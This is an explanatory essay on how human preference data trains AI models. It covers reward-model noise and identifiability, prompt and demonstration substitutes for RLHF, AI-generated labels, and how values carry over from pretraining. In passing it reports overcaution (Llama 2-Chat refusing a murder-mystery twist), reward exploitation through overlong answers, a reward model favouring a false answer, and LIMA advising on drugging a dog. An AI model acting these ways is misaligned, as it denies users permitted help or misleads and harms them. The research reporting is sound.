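Random errors are still a relatively mild problem, because they weaken a preference without reversing it. If people prefer answer A 90% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped, A wins

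$$0.3 + (1 - 2\times 0.3)\times 0.9 = 66\%$$

of the comparisons. A is still ahead, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.66. For two answers that are nearly tied, detecting the difference would take about six times as many labels. More data can make up for this kind of error, but not for a bias that the annotators share.

Shen and colleagues found little evidence that pairs of very different answers are more informative. Training on such pairs often helped their 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones.

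A small, carefully labeled dataset can train a strong reward model. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer2, most of them judged by three to five people, and it scored 91.5 out of 100 on RewardBench. Giving more weight to stronger preferences raised the score to 92.7. Their best version scored 94.1, ranking first among more than 140 models in October 2024, but it was also trained on HelpSteer2's separate ratings of each answer.

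Much of this result comes from the starting model, an assistant that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. It scored 84.0 when simply asked to judge the pairs. RewardBench scores may also overstate the improvement. Liu and colleagues found that gains above about 80 often failed to carry over to other tests, and Nvidia's model averaged 71.6 on the seven benchmarks they used.

Skywork-Reward-V2 tested what a very large dataset adds. It started with 40 million public pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools. Language models, with the human-checked examples in their prompts, then labeled more pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and AI judges filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human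 involvement, partly by checking their labels against a reward model trained only on human-verified data.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, far above Nvidia's much larger model. The result depended on filtering as well as quantity. In tests on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small initial set did not improve the model, while adding filtered pairs kept improving it as their number grew. About 290,000 filtered pairs, 1.8% of that version, were enough to train a model that beat the best previous open reward model. Liu and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in discarded pairs and trained on those, which raised the final average to 88.6.

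They also measured how much human checking contributed to the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, less than the largest difference (0.6) that Liu and colleagues had found between the batches of data used in the test. Giving annotators notes on what a good answer to each prompt required brought the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants, brought it to 3.2. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the extra checking rather than from quick human preferences. Several of the benchmarks test whether answers are correct, which favors this kind of work.

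Collecting millions more comparisons may also improve an assistant's accuracy more than its tone. Liu and colleagues cite concurrent work in which reward models kept improving with more data on objective preferences but not on subjective ones, though that result may not hold generally.

### What no number of comparisons can settle

Some differences between reward functions never affect the outcome of a comparison, so no amount of data can reveal them. The data narrow the possibilities to a set of reward functions but can't single out one, which theorists call partial identifiability.

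The simplest case is a shift that depends on the prompt. Adding a quantity c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because only the gaps between scores matter. One reward model might score two poems 2 and 1, and another might score them 102 and 101, yet both fit the labels equally well. The shift also doesn't affect which poem the ideal policy writes, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, and the rescaling by Z(x) cancels that factor.

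The shift matters when someone compares scores between prompts, such as to find the requests an assistant handles worst. A high score might mean the answer is good or only that the prompt has a large c(x). OpenAI, Anthropic, and Gao and colleagues recentered their scores so that some set of answers averaged zero. That removes one overall constant but leaves any differences in c(x) between prompts.

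Comparisons can also leave the size of a preference unknown. If everyone always chooses A over B, a one-point gap and a ten-point gap in score both put A first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can infer the size only when labels disagree, and only if people disagree in the way the model assumes. This matters because the ideal policy depends on scores divided by the penalty strength β, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the policy as making β ten times smaller.

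The most serious gap is with answers unlike any that people compared. Suppose every answer in a dataset has between 50 and 300 words, and the longer one usually wins. A reward model that favors length without limit fits those labels, and so does one that penalizes anything over 400 words. Another million comparisons in the same range would not distinguish the two. Gao and colleagues use length as their example of this failure. In experiments similar to InstructGPT, they had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

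Anthropic's reward models failed in a similar way on a question about US presidential elections. They strongly preferred a detailed, fluent answer containing a factual error to one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The false answer stated that there are 270 electors in total, when 270 is the number needed to win. Anthropic's researchers had written the false answer, and Bai and colleagues suspect this contributed to the mistake, since the reward models had been trained only on comparisons between models' answers.

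Accuracy on held-out comparisons can't reveal such failures, because the held-out answers resemble the training answers. Reinforcement learning makes the failures more likely by moving the policy toward whatever scores highest, including kinds of answers that no labeler has seen. The scores for those answers depend on how the reward model extrapolates, which partly reflects its pretraining.

New comparisons help most when they cover the answers the policy has started to give. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. Under those assumptions, splitting a total distance d into k rounds, with fresh feedback before each, adds b·d·log k to the final true score.

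Anthropic tested this idea while holding the number of comparisons fixed. One assistant learned from about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons between answers from Anthropic's earliest models. Another learned from the same number, split equally among the early models, rejection sampling and models trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The newer answers are the most likely reason, although Bai and colleagues caution that the quality of their crowdworkers probably also improved during the project.

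## Experiments that remove or replace the human comparisons

Varying the number of human comparisons shows the effect of adding more. To find out how an assistant would behave without any, researchers have replaced them with substitutes such as a prompt, a few demonstrations or labels from another model. If the resulting assistant behaves as well as one trained with RLHF, human comparisons weren't necessary for that behavior, but they may still have caused it in assistants trained on them, such as InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat. A failed substitute shows even less, because a better prompt or better demonstrations might have worked.

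### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

OpenAI tested the stages of its own recipe. Plain GPT-3 did worst with labelers, followed by GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples, then the SFT model, then InstructGPT. In direct comparisons between the largest models, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts these rates into gaps in score:

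$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \qquad \ln\frac{0.71}{0.29} \approx 0.90$$

By this measure, the prompt closed nearly half the gap without any training. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the prompt used was the one whose answers scored highest with the reward model. Because the reward model was trained on human comparisons, those comparisons influenced the choice of prompt, even though the baseline was meant to exclude them.

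The last step, from the SFT model to InstructGPT, comes closest to measuring what the comparisons added. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time, a gap of about 1.0. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, because reinforcement learning exposed InstructGPT to about 31,000 customer prompts, while the SFT model had seen only 1,430. But the researchers also used the reward model to choose the best version of the SFT model, which narrowed the gap by making the baseline stronger than demonstrations alone would have.

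The gaps are also inconsistent with one another. The SFT model was better than prompted GPT-3, yet InstructGPT led both by about the same amount. The margins of error, 2 and 4 percentage points, are wide enough to explain this.

Even with the prompt, the largest GPT-3 still lost to the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. The test prompts came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers wrote for GPT-3.

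OpenAI also tried replacing its human data with much larger public datasets. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, on about a million from T0, both collections of standard language tasks with written instructions. The resulting models did about as well as prompted GPT-3 and worse than the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

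Ouyang and colleagues blame the choice of tasks. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The public datasets had nearly 80 times as many examples, but this did not make up for the mismatch with what customers asked for.

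### A long prompt in place of training

Anthropic started with a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, placed before the user's text (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). In each conversation, a polite and accurate assistant helped someone with a task. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without tuning them for any test. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behavior. The base model had apparently generalized the assistant's character from the examples to situations they didn't cover.

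A long prompt uses up space and computation in every conversation. Context distillation avoids this by training the model to behave as if the prompt were present:

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The loss is smallest when the model in training, without the prompt, makes the same predictions as the original model with it. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have a different effect. For example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list makes counting sequences more likely in general, but doesn't make the model start its next answer with 64.

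Distillation made the model only slightly worse, with contractors preferring the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. Shortening the prompt to a single conversation also seemed to make the model worse.

Bai and colleagues then used the distilled model as the baseline for Anthropic's RLHF models, with crowdworkers' choices converted to Elo scores. A model with a lead of Δ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

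$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A model that leads by 100 Elo points wins 64% of the time, and one point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The prompted model's 53% win rate against the distilled one is a lead of about 21 Elo points. InstructGPT's 71% win rate against prompted GPT-3 would be a lead of about 156.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final RLHF models to the distilled ones, and Bai and colleagues describe the benefit as equivalent to a large increase in model size. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) explains that Anthropic dropped context distillation in its next project because it had brought little benefit compared with reinforcement learning. For Anthropic's models of 2021 and 2022, a prompt alone did not produce an assistant that people liked as much as one trained with RLHF.

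RLHF improved the programming scores of Anthropic's larger code models, even though the company's crowdworkers had hardly discussed code. Prompting the original code model with a couple of programming examples, without RLHF, worked slightly better.

### A thousand demonstrations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), at Meta and several universities, trained the model LIMA without human comparisons or reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, 200 of which they wrote themselves in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant. Another 750 came from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from a collection of language tasks.

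Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases.

None of these rivals used the same base model as LIMA, so LIMA may have done well against DaVinci003 because its base model was better, rather than because demonstrations are a good substitute for comparisons. Testing that would have required a version of LLaMA trained with RLHF. The experiment did include Alpaca, another version of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA's answers to Alpaca's, which is good evidence that careful selection of demonstrations can matter more than quantity.

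In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange examples 16-fold, but the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers did not improve. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

Adding a few training examples could also have a large effect. LIMA was trained on no conversations longer than one exchange, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After training with 30 added dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model how conversation works, so the base model, LLaMA, must have learned most of that in pretraining.

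LIMA did less well at refusing, and only 13 of its training examples involved toxic or malicious requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When someone wanted to drug the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it suggested an antihistamine and gave dosing guidelines. Zhou and colleagues also warn that unlucky sampling or an adversarial prompt often produced a weak answer, a problem that average preference rates can hide.

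Human judgments of quality influenced LIMA too. Stack Exchange users' votes selected 400 of its 1,000 demonstrations, because Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to each question and required a score of at least 10. The researchers also chose the final version of the model by hand, because its answers improved even as the standard measure of fit got worse. LIMA did, however, remove the step of training a model on comparisons of its own answers.

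### Three examples and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, removed the fine-tuning as well. They first measured how much a model's choice of words had changed in training. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base version of Llama 2 the same prompt and answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token Llama 2-Chat had chosen.

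The base model also ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions, and in its top three at 92.2%. The words that changed most were greetings, transitions such as "However", and the wording of apologies and refusals. Factual content changed much less; in an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua".

These percentages understate the effect of training, because the base model was always given the chat model's earlier words. With 22.3% of tokens different, a base model writing on its own would depart from the chat model's answer after four or five tokens on average, even if the differences were evenly spread, and they were concentrated near the beginning. The base model could supply the right answer after the opening "Thank you for asking! The", but might write more questions without it. A single early "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal,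 yet the method would count it as one changed token among hundreds.

This method also cannot isolate the effect of comparisons, because Lin and colleagues found similarly few changed tokens in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, two assistants trained only on demonstrations.

They then wrote a fixed prompt called URIAL, made up of general instructions and three sample answers. It is 1,011 tokens long, about a seventh the length of Anthropic's prompt. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. The table gives the averages.

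| Base model | Without examples | With URIAL | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (Llama 2-Chat, RLHF) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (Llama 2-Chat, RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (Mistral-Instruct, SFT) |

With three examples, URIAL closed 91% of the gap between the smaller Llama 2 and its RLHF version. The remaining difference was mostly in safety, where URIAL scored 4.29 out of 5 and Llama 2-Chat scored 5.00. Using eight examples raised URIAL's safety score to 4.97 but slightly lowered its other scores.

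However, URIAL's examples did reflect human preferences. Lin and colleagues modeled them on ChatGPT's style, including its frequent lists, which they think come from a reward model trained on human feedback. They adapted the general instructions from Llama 2-Chat's system prompt. Ordinary examples with plain answers did far worse, averaging 3.18 with the smaller Llama 2. Human comparisons may have revealed that people like the more elaborate style, but once that style is known, a short prompt is enough to copy it.

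*In-Context Alignment* (2023) used the same kind of shortcut more directly. It gave base Llama 2 relevant examples from a pool of 9,716, and GPT-3.5 had written every answer in the pool.

The judge, GPT-4, may have favored this style too, since OpenAI trained it with RLHF. But people's choices between pairs of answers agreed with the AI judgments 87.8% of the time, so the scores didn't just reflect GPT-4's biases. Average scores can still hide differences in behavior. The larger Llama 2-Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, apparently treating the request as harmful, while URIAL handled such questions more flexibly. The excess caution is therefore more likely to have come from Meta's training than from the base model, although we can't tell from this example whether Meta's comparisons or its safety demonstrations caused it.

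### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues concluded from LIMA that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant.

Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis comes from its vague terms. If "format" covers only greetings and bullet points, the hypothesis implies that feedback had a minor effect. If it also covers whether to refuse, agree with the user or admit ignorance, the hypothesis is compatible with feedback having a large effect. "Capabilities" is also vague. Some critics, including Lambert, took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance, but they found that performance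 on many tasks kept improving with much more training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced these terms with their measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program to reach a given score need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model's weights. Prompts like URIAL worked best for the shortest programs, training examples like LIMA's for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest. One program of 3,992 bits raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4.

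In the same experiments, the best program got a pretrained 3-billion-parameter model to 58.4% on grade-school math, and that program was about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. The developer's post-trained version scored 82.8%. On following instructions, the scores were 49.6% and 70.5%, respectively. Even allowing for practice on the tests' own training data, post-training probably did more than make existing abilities easier to reach with a short prompt.

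Critics have also tested the hypothesis by restricting which parts of the network can change. In work that Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, Chen and colleagues trained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into words. This did not produce good mathematical reasoning, so they concluded that learning to reason is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a change can be simple without being confined to the last layer. In their tests, training only that layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

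Studies of the networks' internals give the hypothesis partial support. According to the research reviewed in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT changes how confidently a model responds more than where it stores facts, and the final layers matter most for following instructions. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base and post-trained models using probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal state, and found that probes trained on one version generally worked on the other. From the middle layers onward, swapping the two versions' internal representations of a text did not change the model's judgment of it. In some models, however, less of the information reached the point where the model gives its answer. Post-training left the representation of the text largely intact but changed how the model used it.

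Bai, Jones and colleagues had asked a similar question about whether RLHF teaches new skills or concentrates the model on things it already does. They found that for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. A small change to a policy produces this pattern. For a change of size ε, reward grows in proportion to ε, while KL divergence grows in proportion to ε² because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed. They conjecture that training mostly selects among existing behaviors for as long as this relation holds.

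### Base models that have read assistant transcripts

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted large numbers of its conversations online, and later base models have been trained on some of them. A base model trained on thousands of answers from RLHF-trained assistants can imitate those answers when a prompt sets up a similar conversation. Removing human comparisons from the model's own training doesn't remove the influence of the human feedback that shaped those answers. In the reweighting formula for RLHF, the starting model already gives assistant-like answers a high probability, so a much weaker reweighting is enough to produce them.

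This makes experiments on recent models poor evidence about the first assistants. GPT-3 and Anthropic's 2021 models predate ChatGPT, and prompting them fell well short of RLHF. Prompting with URIAL nearly matched RLHF on one Llama 2 model and beat it on the other. ChatGPT transcripts are unlikely to explain most of that difference, because Meta's pretraining text for Llama 2 ended in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Other possible explanations are that Llama 2 was a stronger base model than GPT-3, that URIAL's prompt used ChatGPT's style, and that GPT-4 judged the responses where OpenAI had used people.

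The problem is more serious for Mistral, which came out in September 2023 without a description of its pretraining data, and for the 2025 models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested. The versions they tested were mostly from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the later stages in which developers often add instruction data. This reduces the problem, but ordinary web text from those years can also contain transcripts. A clean test would be to train two base models on the same text, except with the transcripts filtered out for one of them, and give both the same prompt.

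### AI labels in place of human labels

Another way to remove human comparisons is to have a language model choose the better answer and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Anthropic did this for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* but kept human labels for helpfulness. It trained the final reward model on 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons, so AI supplied about 57% of the labels.

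The AI labels relied on 16 written principles, which Anthropic called a constitution. Training had two stages:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harm. It then criticized its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, going through this process four times per prompt. Anthropic fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
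2. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A language model read both along with one of the principles, such as a request to pick what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label, and RLHF continued as usual from there.

People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a language model generated the other 140,335. No person labeled which answers were harmful, but Anthropic still depended on human comparisons, because the helpful assistant that wrote and revised the answers in the first stage had learned from them.

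Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than Anthropic's earlier RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness. It was also far less evasive and usually explained its objections instead of just declining. The comparison somewhat favored the new model, because Anthropic told crowdworkers in these tests to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The workers who labeled the older data had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion. Part of the improvement therefore came from a change in what Anthropic wanted, which was reflected in the principles but not in the old labels.

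Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a more controlled test at Google. They kept the prompts and answer pairs from existing human preference datasets, but had a large PaLM 2 model choose the better answer in each pair. That model had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. They then trained one small assistant on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and people judged the results.

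| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI scores preferred to SFT | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels in the table was statistically significant. On harmful requests, people rated 88% of the answers harmless when the model was trained with AI labels, 76% with human labels and 64% with SFT alone. The human labels for that task came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, where crowdworkers often had to choose between two bad answers, so they were an unusually weak baseline. Training on both kinds of label did no better than training on human labels alone.

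The version with direct scores had no reward model. Instead, a small PaLM 2 model rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and that rating was the reward. For helpful dialogue, the rater was the same model that training started from, yet people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. The only outside information about what people like came from the prompts and the rating instructions, so the model must already have been able to recognize better answers than the ones it usually wrote.

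This is strong evidence that fresh human labels are not always necessary. The main experiment did use some human comparisons, but only to select a labeling prompt. Lee and colleagues tested different prompts against 3,000 to 4,000 human choices per task, far fewer than in the full datasets, and used the prompt whose labels best matched those choices.

### Written specifications

With AI labels, people influence the assistant mainly by writing a very short description of what they want. At 1 bit per token, URIAL's whole prompt holds about 126 bytes and Anthropic's 14 conversations hold less than a kilobyte, while InstructGPT's rankings could hold up to 77 kilobytes. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues note that their principles contain so few bits that they are worth studying carefully. They chose the principles ad hoc for research, and recommend that a wider group of people develop them in future.

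Written principles are also easier to correct than labels. Anthropic trained some of its models for too long, and they became preachy, ending answers with assurances that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreacting and accusing the user, and the answers seemed to improve. Making a similar correction to human labels would have required collecting new comparisons, or at least relabeling the old ones.

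A short text can do this only because the model has already learned roughly what words like "ethical" and "harmful" mean. When Anthropic varied the number of principles used to revise answers, the harmlessness scores hardly changed, though more principles made the answers more varied. This suggests that much of the standard came from the model's existing concept of harm rather than the exact wording of the principles. The people who write a principle choose its general aim, but how it applies in most cases depends on what the model has already learned.

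Developers have since made their specifications longer and broader. In January 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its Claude models, replacing a list of separate principles with a long explanation of the reasons behind them. Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganized its own specification in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Where the specification no longer covers style, the model has to learn it from pretraining, demonstrations or preference labels.

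## Tracing an assistant's values to pretraining, demonstrations or preference data

Written principles rely on what a base model has already learned, which may differ between base models. Several recent studies trace a model's values by measuring them at successive stages of training, or by changing one part of the training and keeping the rest fixed. "Values" here means something measurable, such as which words a reward model scores highest or which side an assistant takes on immigration. Most of the models studied are open and have 2 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the largest InstructGPT model, and they are several years newer. These studies show how training can pass on values, but not how much of InstructGPT's character came from each stage.

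### Values that reward models inherit

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it may have leanings that no labeler gave it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such leanings with a method called exhaustive token search. They gave a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the results. The results therefore don't depend on which answers a model happens to write. In earlier work, they had tested two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom".

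Christian and colleagues then tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To limit computation, they scored only words from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values. One dictionary separates words of agency, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "ability"), from words of communion, which concern relationships ("family", "friendship").

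For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, while the Gemma-based models' top ten averaged five communion words and no agency words. Both families scored love and friendship highly, but only the Llama-based models scored words like "Freedom" similarly high.

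The same split appeared in the language models underneath. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave to these words, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the ones with pretraining alone. They also used the algebra behind DPO, which allows any two language models to be treated as the "before" and "after" of reward training. The implied reward for a token is the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. For tokens that neither model would ever write, this ratio can be enormous and meaningless, so they weighted it by the average probability:

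$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. In one comparison of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. The difference is therefore unlikely to be limited to small models, although this comparison used only one question.

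To see whether preference data could remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. They used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, or about 77,000 from another dataset, Skywork. In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stayed about the same. Larger datasets left smaller gaps, and it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. The choice between the two datasets mattered little.

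Other results from the study suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and its gap with the other two remained after 106,000 pairs. Gemma- and Llama-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed clearly. That team's method deliberately preserved the starting model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too. Christian and colleagues note that they would need more targeted experiments to tell whether it did.

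They also caution that they tracked only two kinds of value in these runs, and that correcting many at once may take more data. One-word answers are a narrow test, although their earlier experiments with longer answers gave similar patterns. The controlled runs started from assistants that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so some of the initial gap could have come from those companies' feedback. That feedback is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the purely pretrained versions also differed.

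### Stances before and after preference training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed assistants through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. They took 550 questions from the prompts in PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics. One was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular points in training, each model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

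Averaging over a topic T gives v(T)ₛ, the model's probability of taking stance s. The study uses two measures of how this changes during a stage of training:

$$\text{drift magnitude} = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s \qquad \text{drift time} = \frac{\text{steps to reach the extreme}}{\text{total steps}}$$

The "extreme" is the highest or lowest probability the stance reaches during the stage. A model counts as having reached it once the stance's probability is within the 95% confidence interval. A drift magnitude of 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09 means the probability changed by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first 9% of training.

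Those were the figures for neutral answers on immigration when a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model was trained on WildChat, a set of real ChatGPT conversations. When the same model was trained on Alpaca's synthetic demonstrations, neutral answers rose by 1 point and supportive ones by 15. The model's stances followed those in the data, where Bhatia and colleagues classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach political positions.

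The researchers then applied preference optimization using UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, comparing PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that does not refer back to the starting model and stops widening the gap between two answers once the preferred one leads by a set margin. The table gives the drift magnitudes for UltraFeedback in percentage points, listing changes in support, neutrality and opposition in that order.

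| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +5, −5, +1 | +11, −10, 0 | +20, −18, −1 |
| DPO | +7, −13, +6 | +2, −12, +10 | +1, −10, +10 |
| SimPO | +11, −10, 0 | +18, −17, −1 | +27, −24, −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues call this "minimal to no value drift", which is a little too strong, since SimPO raised support on climate questions by 27 points. But most of the changes were much smaller than the 38-point change from fine-tuning on WildChat.

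The researchers' explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets took nearly the same stances. Most pairs differed in length, tone or writing style. To test this, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained some models with the supportive answers marked as preferred and others with the labels reversed.

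With these pairs, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points when the labels favored support. When they favored opposition, which the fine-tuned model had rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. SimPO raised support by 15 points. PPO changed support by 0 points with one set of labels and −2 with the other. So pairs with contrasting values could change a model's stance substantially, but only with some training methods.

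The PPO result matters most for the first assistants, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used PPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the result to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty allowed more drift. But PPO had raised support on immigration by 11 points with UltraFeedback, so the penalty is probably not the whole explanation. The effect of a given penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. InstructGPT's penalty coefficient, β, was 0.02, which may have constrained its policy much less.

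A much larger comparison also points to demonstrations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the finished models. The fine-tuned versions behaved very similarly to the finished ones in tests of refusals, unsafe answers, cheating on programming tasks and decisions in ethical dilemmas. The team had not expected this, and does not claim that it holds for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

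Demonstrations can contain the effects of earlier preference training. ChatGPT wrote the answers in the WildChat dataset, and Bhatia and colleagues think models trained on those answers became neutral because ChatGPT tends to give neutral answers. That tendency may have come partly from OpenAI's labelers.

Demonstrations can shift a model's values without mentioning them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models to favor the opinions of one social group over another. These models then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Smaller models trained only on those answers moved toward their teacher's opinions, even when the two came from different model families.

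### Too few labels, or labels without contrast

Preference labels can fail to change a value because there are too few of them, or because the answers they compare do not differ in that value. More labels of the same kind help in the first case but not in the second. The Bradley–Terry model makes the difference easy to see. Suppose an answer's score has a part for style, f, and a part for stance, s, with weights a and b:

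$$r = a f + b s \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r_w - r_l = a\,(f_w - f_l) + b\,(s_w - s_l)$$

If both answers take the same stance, the last term is zero whatever b is. A million such pairs could determine the weight on style very precisely but would provide no direct evidence about the weight on stance, so the reward model would keep whatever stance weight it inherited from pretraining. A thousand pairs whose answers differ in stance could be more informative about that weight, even with noisy labels.

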